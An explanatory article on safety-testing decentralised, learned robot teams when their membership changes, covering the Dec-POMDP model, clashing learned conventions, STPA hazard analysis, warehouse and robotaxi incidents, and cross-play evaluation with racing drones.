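# Testing decentralised robot teams for safety when the team changes

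## Robot teams without a central controller, and how a team can change

In a decentralised robot team, each robot chooses its own actions from what it senses and the messages it receives, without a central controller. Engineers have proposed such teams for factories, harvesting, ports, parcel delivery and disaster relief, partly because coordinating every machine from one place gets harder as the fleet grows. A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into an action. In recent designs the policy is usually a neural network, and engineers train the whole team's networks together through multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with rewards.

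Robots that learn this way learn to work with the teammates they have in training, but teams change. A *team configuration* consists of the number of robots, the policies they run, their bodies and sensors, and the communication links between them. A configuration is *unfamiliar* if it never occurred in training. A team with an excellent record may fail in an unfamiliar configuration, and on a warehouse floor that failure can cause a collision, a blocked exit or a dropped load.

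Central software plans the movements of most warehouse fleets in use today. The worry about learned, decentralised teams is mostly about systems that nobody has yet deployed widely.

### What each robot knows and decides

In a warehouse, for example, twenty robots might carry shelves between a storage area and a row of packing stations. Each robot repeats the same cycle several times a second. Its sensors supply its own position and heading, the location of its current goal, and the positions of the six nearest robots. Its radio receives short messages from robots within range. The robot's policy takes these inputs and a memory of the last few seconds, and outputs one action (drive forward, turn left, turn right, wait, or work the lift) and perhaps a message. Events at the far end of the warehouse don't affect this output unless a neighbour sends a message about them.

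A centrally planned fleet, by contrast, relies on one agent to coordinate the robots. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), a review centred on industrial uses, describes a central agent that stays in continuous contact with every robot, calculates the cost of giving each task to each robot, and assigns the tasks accordingly. Path planning can also be centralised. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on one standard method, prioritised planning. The software ranks the robots and finds a path for each in turn, avoiding the paths already found. Adding a robot means finding one more path. The method can leave a low-ranked robot without a path, but the planner detects this before any robot moves.

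The drawback of central management is that it depends on the radio. According to the same review, it suits known buildings with a stable wireless network. Each robot in a decentralised team needs contact only with its neighbours, but the team's solutions are mostly good only locally, because no robot has data about the distant ones.

### The formal model

Researchers usually write such a team down as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov decision process" means that the next state of the world depends, up to chance, only on the present state and the actions in it. "Partially observable" means that a robot receives only part of that state, and "decentralised" that each robot acts on its own part. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use a version with these ingredients, here filled in for the warehouse:

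- M robots, numbered i = 1 to M.
- A set S of states. One state s is everything true of the floor at one instant: where each robot and shelf is, who carries what, how full each battery is.
- For each robot, a set Aᵢ of actions.
- A transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state and the actions of all M robots together.
- For each robot, a set Oᵢ of possible observations, and a function that determines which observation it gets.
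- One reward r for the whole team at each time step, say a point for every delivery and a penalty for every collision.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon, the number of steps in one episode.

Robot i never receives the state s. It has only its history hᵢ, the record of its own observations and actions so far, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. Messages fit in without extra machinery: to send one is an action, to receive one is an observation. Training then looks for the policies that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

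maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

This is an expected total, which matters for safety because enough deliveries can outweigh a collision. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 100. Ignoring the discount, a team that makes 1,200 deliveries with one collision scores 1,100 and beats a careful team that makes 1,000 deliveries with none.

The model also shows why a change of teammates is such an awkward thing. T depends on the actions of all the robots, yet robot i controls only one of them, so its teammates' habits are part of how its world behaves. If, for simplicity, every policy reacts only to the current state, the world that robot i faces is

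Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where −i stands for everyone except robot i, and the sum runs over every combination of actions the others might take. Replace π₋ᵢ and Tᵢ changes, even if the floor, the shelves and robot i itself stay exactly as they were. The result is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, and no inspection of the building would reveal it.

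### Training together, running apart

Tᵢ also changes during training, because all the teammates are learning at once. One remedy is to treat the team as a single learner that picks a joint action for everybody. With twenty robots and five actions each, that learner has about 95 trillion joint actions to choose from at every step, and all the information has to reach one place even after deployment. Alternatively, each robot can learn by itself and treat the others as part of its environment. This scales well, but the environment's behaviour keeps changing as the other robots learn.

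*Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) describes the popular compromise, *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the full state is available. In a common form of the method, a second network, the critic, takes in the full state and estimates how much reward the team can expect from it. The training algorithm then makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. The critic is useful because one reward covers the whole team, and a robot cannot work out from its own observations whether a bad score came from its own mistake or from a robot three aisles away. The policy receives only the history that the robot will have in service, never the full state. After training, the engineers discard the critic and load the policies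 onto the robots.

The robots in a team often all share one set of network weights, which speeds up learning. It also means that each robot trains only with copies of itself. The basic method does not require the trained policy to check whether its current teammates resemble those copies.

### What can change

Five kinds of change matter, and a real warehouse will meet all of them sooner or later.

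- The number of robots. An operator hires extra machines for December. Policies from a small team may not carry over to a larger one, and Wang, Damani and colleagues point out that retraining for each new team size is expensive.
- The teammates' policies. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues give the case of a box that takes three robots to lift, in a warehouse with robots from two companies. Some lifting teams will then contain both makes. A software update that reaches only half a fleet has the same effect with no second company involved.
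- Bodies and sensors. The warehouse buys a newer model that has only a forward-facing camera. It gets no warning of a robot coming up behind it, and its older teammates have never had to allow for that.
- Links. Staff put up a row of steel racking, and the robots on either side of it stop receiving each other's messages.
- A failed member. A robot's battery dies in the middle of an aisle. This is not the same as a team with one robot fewer, because the body is still there, in the way, and the others have to find out that it will not move.

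These changes also arrive together. The extra machines for December may well be a newer model with newer software.

### Teammates who have never met

Research on cooperating with unknown teammates is called *ad hoc teamwork*. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination, which rules out joint training and a shared protocol agreed in advance. The usual example is a football match among strangers in a park. Research on the problem began at least fifteen years before the survey. It became a formal challenge in 2010, when Peter Stone and colleagues called for an agent that could cooperate "efficiently and robustly" with teammates it did not know, on tasks to which all of them could contribute. RoboCup, the robot football competition, later ran a drop-in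 contest to test this ability.

Two further assumptions define the problem, namely that the newcomer has no control over how its teammates behave and that everybody shares a common goal. Joint training does not require a robot to adapt to such teammates, and Mirsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which performing well within the trained team often meant performing worse with strangers.

Most of this research puts one adaptable agent among strangers. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues extend it to a group in which the designer trained N of the M agents but not the other M − N. They use a small game to show why the extension matters. The same game can be set at a doorway one robot wide, where three robots are waiting. All three choose at the same moment whether to go or stay, and the team succeeds if exactly one goes. A stranger goes with probability 1/3.

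When one trained robot is teamed with two strangers, each of which goes with probability 1/3, training cannot improve the team's chance of success. If the trained robot goes, the team succeeds when both strangers stay, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it stays, the team succeeds when exactly one stranger goes, with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. With two trained robots and one stranger, training can help. If both trained robots run the same single-robot policy and choose independently, the best they can reach is again 4/9. If one always goes and the other always stays, the team succeeds whenever the stranger stays, with probability 2/3. The right behaviour therefore depends on the mix of known and unknown robots, even when the strangers and the doorway behave the same way. A good result with one mix is weak evidence about another.

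In the warehouse example, the twenty robots have trained together and work well. Before the busy season, the operator adds ten more of the same model, with the same sensors and radio. The new robots trained on the same task and reward, but in a separate training run, and they work with each other as well as the original twenty do. In the notation above, M goes from 20 to 30 and ten of the policies are new. In the notation of Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, the first training run supplies N = 20 of the M = 30 robots.

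Adding ten robots from one training run to a floor of twenty from another increases crowding by half. Of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty robots, 200 combine policies that were never trained together. The two groups may have learned different conventions, such as which side to pass on. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues found incompatible conventions even between teams trained with the same algorithm. If the robots learned their own message code, the newcomers may be unable to interpret it. The software will still run without an error message, because each policy takes in only the six nearest robots.

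Unlike strangers in a park, the operator can retrain all thirty robots together. That takes time and money, and it produces a third set of policies that somebody must test from scratch.

### What runs in warehouses today

In the largest warehouse fleets whose operators publish details, central software decides where the robots go. Amazon had put a million robots into more than 300 sites by mid-2025. *DeepFleet* (2025), an Amazon Robotics paper on neural networks that forecast a fleet's traffic a minute ahead, describes a warehouse model in which a central coordinator issues the tasks. On seven warehouse floors not used in training, the best of four designs predicted the share of time that robots lose because of other robots with an error of 3.4%. Amazon says that DeepFleet already helps to assign tasks and route robots around congestion, with a 10% gain in efficiency, though in the same article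 it describes congestion forecasts as the first use and the assignment of robots to tasks as a longer-term goal. In either case, the learned model supports fleet-wide coordination, which is different from running a learned policy on each robot with no central controller.

Ocado, which builds automated grocery warehouses, has more than 17,000 robots, and its orchestration software communicates with them ten times a second to plan their movements (Ocado Group, 2026). According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, each robot gets clearance for a particular location on the grid and reports when it has left its square. A robot that breaks down therefore keeps its square, and no other robot drives into it. Volvo relies even more on central control. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes a Volvo truck factory where six robots carry mufflers 150 metres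 through mixed traffic, up to 130 times a day. The engineers took the expensive sensors and computers off the robots. Instead, ceiling cameras locate the robots, a central planner sends them motion plans over Wi-Fi, and they follow the plans by counting wheel turns.

Many fleets combine central and local control. *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control to Manage Fleets* (2025) calls the pairing of a central scheduler with a separate controller for each robot a successful strategy. The German industry interface VDA 5050, which lets one control system run robots from different makers, has also moved towards shared control. Since version 3.0, robots with enough autonomy can plan their own routes between set waypoints, inside zones where the central system sets the rules, and can send it their planned paths, as VDA (2026) announced in April. The central system still assigns orders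 and resolves deadlocks, in which robots block each other. Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a robot that loses its connection can act alone for a while, but only as far as the last point the central system had released. The document also states that it should not be used as a safety standard.

None of these fleets consists of robots that run jointly trained policies and coordinate without a central controller. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), from the warehouse-automation firm KNAPP and three universities, write that neural policies often lack formal safety guarantees and are hard to inspect. They write that large deployments rely instead on fast planners that human experts design and tune for a particular floor. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work at the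 warehouse firm Symbotic, trained a network to choose the ranking for prioritised planning and got on average 25% more throughput in simulation than with random rankings. They still write that learning has not universally displaced strong planners that don't use it.

The industry may not adopt learned decentralised teams. Eder and colleagues directed AI coding agents to write a new planner in ordinary source code. In a simulated warehouse with 65 robots, it completed 58.9% more orders than KNAPP's tuned production software, and the group proved that, under stated assumptions, it never causes a collision. If AI can write planners like that, the case for putting a neural policy on every robot is weaker. However, central planning can also perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. On a 13-robot floor that KNAPP's software had not been tuned for, it completed about 28 orders an hour, compared with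 191 for the new planner.

All of these are ground robots. Drone fleets have different radio links and traffic rules, so the same may not be true of them.

Some robots are beginning to plan more of their own work. Amazon is piloting a new version of Proteus, its cart-moving robot, in its laboratories and plans to use it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. A worker tells it what needs doing, and it works out the priority, route and timing. A robot that plans its own work can still be directed by a central traffic system, so this is not yet a decentralised team. When several such robots need the same aisle, either a central system or the robots' own policies must determine which goes first, and whoever approves the robots for service should find out which it is.

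## Identifying how a coordination failure could cause harm

When two robots in an aisle fail to coordinate, the usual result is a short delay. An injury requires further conditions, such as the robots moving too fast to brake in time, a person standing nearby, or a fire alarm going off while the robots block the exit. Whoever approves a robot team needs to trace each step from the coordination failure to the injury, because a safety measure at any step can prevent the injury.

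### From a mismatch to an accident

In the warehouse example, ten robots from a second training run join the original twenty. Suppose the twenty learned to keep right in the aisles and the ten learned to keep left. Each habit is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if everyone follows it. Two robots from the same group that meet head-on move to opposite sides of the aisle and pass. When an original robot meets a newcomer, the original moves to its right and the newcomer moves to its left. Because they face each other, both end up on the same side of the aisle.

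If the robots are too close to stop, they collide. Because they carry shelves, the impact can throw goods onto a person in the next aisle. It can also damage a battery, which can then catch fire.

If both brake in time, they deadlock, each waiting for the other to move. In 1971 Coffman and colleagues set out four conditions for deadlock among computer programs that also apply to robots in aisles. Only one robot fits in a stretch of aisle, each robot keeps its place while it waits for the next one, nothing can force it to give up that place, and the robots wait for each other in a circle. Two robots are enough to form a circle, but a dozen can form one around a block of shelves. Removing any one condition prevents deadlock. For example, letting one robot order another to reverse removes the third condition.

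Most deadlocks only cost money. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) writes that deadlocks reduce throughput and reliability, and that existing methods often neglect them at the planning stage. In Müller's simulations, policies trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning beat fixed rules on complex, congested floors. On simple or roomy floors, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing.

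A deadlock between two robots can kill people if it blocks an emergency exit during a fire. A worker can also get hurt walking onto the floor to free the two robots while the other twenty-eight are still driving.

Robots sometimes keep moving without making progress, which is called a *livelock*. Suppose two robots meet in an aisle, and each one's policy is to wait two seconds and then try the other side. Both switch at once and block each other again, and because their delays are identical, this can continue until a battery runs low. People who meet in a corridor do this too, but their timing varies, so they soon get past. A livelock obstructs an aisle as thoroughly as a deadlock does, but an alarm that detects only stationary robots will miss it.

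Robots that carry a load together can drop it without touching each other. Suppose two robots carry a beam at 1 metre per second, one at each end, when a person steps out in front. Both brake equally hard, but one starts 0.3 seconds after the other and rolls 30 centimetres further. If the supports let the beam slide by only 10 centimetres, it falls. A delay like this could arise if one robot learned to brake when it detects an obstacle and the other learned to brake when it receives a message from its partner.

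A single stopped robot can also hold up much of the fleet. Suppose a robot's battery dies in an aisle that another robot enters every ten seconds, with room for eight to queue behind it. After about 80 seconds, the queue reaches the main corridor and begins to block robots headed elsewhere. The original twenty robots may have learned to turn back when a neighbour stays still for long, but the newcomers may join the queue if no robot broke down during their training.

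### Why robots that pass their own tests can form an unsafe team

Suppose the manufacturer tests every robot by driving it towards a stationary box. The robot travels at 2 metres per second, detects obstacles 4 metres away, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and then loses 1 metre per second of speed every second. Its stopping distance is

0.3 × 2 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.6 metres

so it stops with 1.4 metres to spare, and every robot passes. Two such robots driving at each other need 5.2 metres between them, but they detect each other at 4. They hit while each is still moving at about 1.1 metres per second.

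The original twenty robots never had this accident because they all kept right and so stayed out of each other's way. This convention made up for their short detection range, although nobody had specified the convention or tested for it. A test result for one robot holds only under assumptions about the others. The original robots avoid collisions with robots that keep right, and the newcomers avoid collisions with robots that keep left. Both results are true, but their assumptions fail when the two groups share a floor.

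Safety engineers know this pattern from systems that involve no learning. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguishes unreliable systems from unsafe ones with the example of a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The craft was NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, and the likely trigger was a jolt from the landing legs as they unfolded. The legs, sensors and software all worked as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which concerns a robot for breast screening, lists mismatched timing and incorrect assumptions between parts of a system among the causes of such accidents. Mismatched timing caused the dropped beam, and incorrect assumptions caused the collision in the aisle.

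Making each robot safe individually would largely prevent collisions, but not other coordination failures. A robot that always kept room to stop, whatever the others did, would not need their cooperation to avoid a collision. In the example, limiting all robots to 1.7 metres per second, 15% below their top speed, reduces the combined stopping distance to 4 metres. This limit does not prevent the deadlock. Two robots that stop whenever their paths are in doubt are individually safe, but they can block each other in an aisle indefinitely. A safety layer that overrides dangerous actions can cause deadlocks in the same way. Robots carrying a shared beam also have to cooperate, because one robot cannot keep it level alone.

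### Applying STPA to the thirty robots

Older hazard analysis methods mostly start with a part that breaks and trace the consequences. An analyst using them would find the dead battery but could easily miss the two conventions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) applied it to vehicles that coordinate on the road, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the practical guide. In STPA, analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how those actions could happen.

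For the warehouse, the losses are injury, damage to goods or the building, and missed deliveries. A hazard, in the handbook's definition as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reproduces it, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A robot standing across a fire exit is therefore a hazard even on a day without a fire. Two hazards are enough to show the method:

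- Spacing: two robots are approaching each other and cannot both stop before they touch.
- Exit: robots or their loads obstruct an emergency exit route and do not clear it.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Each of the thirty robots controls its own wheels and lift, and receives only its own observations and messages from nearby robots. The operator can add robots or stop the fleet, and sees the number of deliveries. The diagram reveals two gaps before anyone examines a policy. First, no controller is responsible for the distance between two robots, because each robot controls only its own movement. Second, robots get no feedback about which training run their neighbours came from, and the operator gets none about how often robots nearly collide.

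The analysts then take each control action and ask in which situations it would create a hazard. STPA prescribes four ways to look:

- The robot does not provide the action. The alarm rings and a robot on the exit route does not drive off.
- The robot provides it when it should not. A robot drives into a narrow aisle while another is coming the other way.
- The timing or order is wrong. A robot moves aside just after the oncoming robot has moved to the same side.
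- The action lasts too long or stops too soon. A robot reverses out of an aisle but stops with its shelf still sticking into the exit route.

This table of questions was designed for one controller at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations of actions in a team. At a doorway one robot wide, going and waiting are each safe for a single robot, but two robots collide if both go and deadlock if both wait. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), a doctoral thesis at MIT, extends STPA to cover such combinations. Analysts using the extended method, STPA-Teaming, search for unsafe combinations of control actions, and in particular for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

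All four problems can occur on the warehouse floor. A gap exists when a robot stops working on the exit route and no other robot has the task of pushing it clear. An overlap exists when two robots both treat the same aisle as theirs. A transfer fails when an original robot sends a message giving up its right of way and the newcomer cannot interpret it. A mismatch exists when the original robots give priority to the robot that arrived first, but the newcomers give it to the one carrying a load.

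Thirty robots with five actions each have about 9 × 10²⁰ joint actions, far too many to check individually. Kopeikin's method groups them into more abstract cases and automates part of the search. At the doorway, for instance, three cases are enough: no robot goes, one goes, or more than one goes.

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe action or combination could arise. For the exit hazard, a scenario might begin with ten extra robots filling the usual waiting places near the packing stations, so that some robots wait on the exit route. The alarm rings, and they all receive an instruction to clear the route. An original robot waits for the newcomer on its left to go first, as it always did in training. The newcomer learned the opposite rule and also waits, so both are still on the route when the first people reach the door.

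Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is only one case study, by the method's inventor. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applied a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to a Norwegian defence programme that flew several drones at once. Observers recorded degraded communication, unclear roles, and misaligned intent between the human operators and the autonomous drones, so at least some of the problems these methods are meant to find occur in practice.

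Analysts can look up the right-of-way rule in ordinary software, but they cannot read a learned policy's rule off the weights of its neural network. The two conflicting rules in the scenario above are therefore guesses until someone tests an original robot and a newcomer in that position. STPA helps analysts find where such a failure could occur, but it does not give the probability that it will. An analysis of the team of twenty robots also does not cover the team of thirty, because the control structure and its assumptions have changed.

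### Turning two hazards into measurable requirements

Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) gives templates for turning unsafe actions into requirements. One of them has the form "controller X shall provide command Y within F seconds of G". Applied to the exit, it might say that each robot shall leave the exit route within 30 seconds of an alarm. Two robots that wait for each other will break this rule, but neither could have kept it alone. If the engineers add "provided its way is free", both robots comply and the exit stays blocked. The requirement has to apply to the team:

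*Within 30 seconds of a fire alarm, and until someone resets it, the marked exit route shall have a clear width of at least 1.2 metres along its whole length, with any mix of original and new robots, up to thirty, and with any one robot out of action anywhere on the floor.*

The figures are placeholders, and the real ones must come from the building's evacuation plan. A tester can use a ceiling camera and a clock to measure compliance, without knowing anything about the robots' policies. The condition about the broken robot matters because a robot might break down on the exit route. If the others cannot push it away, the route has to be wide enough to leave 1.2 metres clear beside it.

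The spacing hazard needs a measure that lets robots pass each other closely in opposite lanes but not drive at each other. One option is to give each robot a *braking strip*, the area of floor that its body and load would sweep if it braked as hard as it could. With the figures above, a robot at full speed has a strip reaching 2.6 metres ahead of it. The requirement is then:

*At no time shall the braking strips of two robots overlap, with any mix of original and new robots, up to thirty, and with any one robot out of action.*

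Two robots in neighbouring lanes may pass because their strips lie side by side without overlapping. Two robots that meet head-on must start braking while they are at least 5.2 metres apart. The rule is stricter than necessary when one robot follows another, since the one in front cannot stop instantly, but it is easy to compute from position logs. Overlaps will also be far more common than collisions, so a trial can expose a problem before anything is damaged.

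Both requirements set limits that apply at every moment, but the training reward is only a total, so a team could improve its score after the ten robots arrive and still violate both requirements every day.

### Accidents in real fleets

The best-known collision in an automated warehouse happened on 16 July 2021 at Ocado's site in Erith, south-east London. Three robots collided on top of the grid they run on, and a fire broke out. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the brigade was called at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning. Fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended. About 800 staff had left the building before the firefighters arrived, and nobody reported an injury.

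Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid and said the site had been operating again since 18 July. The business damage was wider. The Grocer reported that thousands of orders had been cancelled or moved to other sites from the warehouse, which handled around 150,000 a week.

Ocado said in its statement that a collision between three robots caused the fire, but did not explain why they collided or how the collision started a fire. According to the fire brigade's notice, last updated on the morning after the fire, the cause was still under investigation.

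These robots were centrally controlled, not a decentralised team. Three months earlier, CNN (2021) had described the site's 3,000 robots as "not autonomous", with a system like air traffic control planning their routes. They passed within five millimetres of each other at about 4 metres per second. In 2020 Ocado's then technology chief, Paul Clarke, had told Ingenia that autonomous robots dodging one another could never reach the required throughput. The same article presented the square-by-square clearance as a guarantee against collisions. Erith shows that a collision between warehouse robots can force 800 people out of a building, and that central control does not rule such a collision out, but it is not evidence about learned conventions.

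An earlier and much worse fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse, in February 2019, had nothing to do with coordination, though people often mention it together with Erith. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) traced the ignition to electrical arcing while a robot was charging. The automatic detection system missed the fire, an engineer saw it about half an hour later, and staff switched the sprinklers off for five minutes while they tried to deal with the fire themselves. They called the fire service an hour after ignition. The building burned for four days and was a total loss, and Ocado put the cost at £100 million, as BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reported.

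The comparison is still useful for a hazard analysis because how bad a robot accident gets may depend more on the building than on the robots. Both fires started with robots on a grid packed with goods. At Erith, the sprinklers worked and the damage stayed small, which Ocado credited to fire measures it had introduced largely after a 2019 safety review.

In a more recent case, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo later told a city hearing that about 70 remote staff are on duty at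 any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Most of the cars pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions. CBS News also blames lost mobile data links, which Waymo's account does not mention.

A stopped car can endanger people far away by blocking emergency vehicles. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 one evening during the outages, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and says that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

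The taxis had no joint task, so this was not a failure of teamwork like the one in the warehouse example. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that clashing conventions or a change in the fleet's membership played a part. The surroundings changed, many cars responded in the same cautious way, and all of them needed the same small group of people. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, and this is closer to a coordination failure. Clearing such a jam can mean moving particular cars first, which Smith thinks may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

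The warehouse could run into the same bottleneck. Suppose one supervisor can free 30 stuck robots an hour. If there are 20 robots and each gets stuck once an hour, the supervisor can keep up. If the mixed team has 30 robots and each gets stuck 1.5 times an hour, the supervisor gets 45 calls an hour and the backlog grows by 15 every hour. In practice it would grow faster, because robots waiting for help block others.

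As of December 2026, no public investigation appears to have traced an accident to learned decentralised policies in an unfamiliar team configuration. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any such teams are in service. There is also little evidence from similar systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures between AI agents, but it covers agents built on language models and does not claim that its framework extends to narrow reinforcement learning systems.

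Such an accident might also not be recognised as a coordination failure. A public statement that three robots collided would read the same whether the cause was a worn wheel, a lost message or two incompatible conventions. To tell these apart, an investigator would need records that the operator began keeping before the accident: a log of what each robot observed, sent and did, the version of the policy it was running, and a list of the team configurations that occurred in its training. The investigator could then replay the minutes before the accident in simulation, first with the mixed team and then with robots from a single training run. If the collision happens repeatedly with the mixed team and never with the other, the mixture is the likely cause.

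## Checking whether the robots depend on the teammates they trained with

Before the mixed team goes into service, engineers can compare it with robots from a single training run in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. They are checking whether the robots work well with the partners they trained with but much worse with others that are just as competent.

### How training settles on a convention

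Suppose two robots meet head-on in an aisle, and each moves to its own left or its own right. They pass if both choose left or both choose right, and otherwise they block each other. If the first robot chooses left with probability p and the second with probability q, their chance of passing is

P = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Trial-and-error training changes p in whichever direction raises P. The slope of P with respect to p is 2q − 1, which is positive if q is above ½. So if the second robot chooses left slightly more than half the time, training makes the first robot choose left more often, which in turn makes the second do the same. The network weights are random at the start, so p and q begin near ½, each slightly to one side by chance. In this simple model, the robots settle on the side they leaned towards on average at the start. Both outcomes reach P = 1, so one can't tell from the training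 score which occurred.

Half of all training runs therefore end with "keep left" and half with "keep right", and two separate runs disagree half the time. Real policies contain more than one such convention. If two groups of robots must agree on five conventions, each an even choice, they match on all five in only 1 case out of 32.

In the warehouse example, the original twenty robots keep right and the ten newcomers keep left, so all 200 mixed pairs are mismatched, or 46% of all pairs. Each newcomer is mismatched with 20 of the other 29 robots, and each original robot with 10 of them. If the two training runs had happened to produce the same convention, no pairs would be mismatched. An operator who has merged two fleets without trouble may therefore have been lucky, and the next merger could produce mismatches.

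### Self-play and cross-play scores

A *self-play score* measures how well policies perform with the partners they trained with. A *cross-play score* measures how well policies from separate training runs perform together. For a task with two robots, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of runs A and B as

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

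Here J is the expected total reward, A₁ is run A's policy for the first position, and B₂ is run B's policy for the second. The formula averages both arrangements because the positions may differ, for example when one robot carries the front of a beam and the other carries the back.

Suppose engineers train four pairs of robots in separate runs and then simulate 100 head-on meetings for every combination. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many of the 100 meetings end with both robots getting past each other.

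| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 98 | 3 | 97 | 85 |
| Run B | 3 | 97 | 2 | 84 |
| Run C | 97 | 2 | 98 | 86 |
| Run D | 85 | 84 | 86 | 88 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 95, and the cross-play scores in the other cells average 60. The gap of about 36 points measures how much the robots depend on their training partners.

The average of 60 is a poor guide to any pair's score, because no pair in the table scores near it. Runs A and C learned to keep right and run B learned to keep left, so each pair scores either almost perfectly or almost zero. Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, and that a test with few training runs can miss a cluster.

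Run D has the lowest self-play score but is the only one that works with all the others. Its robots slow down and take whichever side the other robot leaves free, and occasionally both robots wait when two of them meet. Engineers who chose a policy by its self-play score would reject the best one for a mixed fleet.

For a safety decision, the cells should hold the quantities in the safety requirements, such as how often braking strips overlap or how long the exit route stays blocked. In the table, the 15 failures between runs A and D could be 15 short deadlocks or 15 collisions. If a cell holds the total reward, enough deliveries can hide a collision.

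Researchers fill such tables with many runs of one training method to judge the method. An operator who owns two fleets needs the result for those two fleets and can't rely on a good average over other runs. With thirty robots, each mix also has its own result, so the operator has to choose which mixes to test.

### Drones that trained together

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) tested how racing drones perform against opponents they had not trained with. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and a collision normally ended a drone's race. Each policy received the drone's own motion, the positions of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every other drone. The drones exchanged no messages.

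The group compared five training methods:

- Alone. A single drone learned to fly fast laps, with no information about other drones.
- Together. Four drones, each with its own network, learned at the same time in the same races.
- Against past versions. One drone raced against saved copies of itself from earlier in its training.
- In a league. One drone raced against its own past versions three-quarters of the time. Otherwise its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, four trained alone and sixteen saved at various stages of joint training.
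- In a league with a simpler network. This network received the other drones as a fixed-length list. The other multi-drone methods used an attention encoder, a component that accepts any number of drones in any order.

For the largest test, the group pooled four saved policies from each method and drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones. It simulated each line-up 64 times from different starting positions, for a total of 64,000 races. Drones trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds a lap, but failed to finish most of their races. Drones trained together took 5.02 seconds and crashed less, but still coped badly with unfamiliar opponents. Training against past versions raised race completion to about 80%, at 5.06 seconds a lap. League-trained drones had the highest completion rate and took 4.96 seconds. With the simpler network, drones hit gates more often than they hit each other, so the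 benefit of the league depended on the network as well as the opponents.

The league-trained drones had some advantage in this test because the pool included policies trained alone and policies trained together, and the drones had practised against both kinds.

In a second test, each policy raced against copies of itself. Drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly when they raced as the same team, because they had settled on complementary lines around the track. When four copies of any one of them raced, average completion dropped to about 60%, presumably because the copies headed for the same line. Drones trained alone did even worse, colliding at the first gate in 85% of four-drone races.

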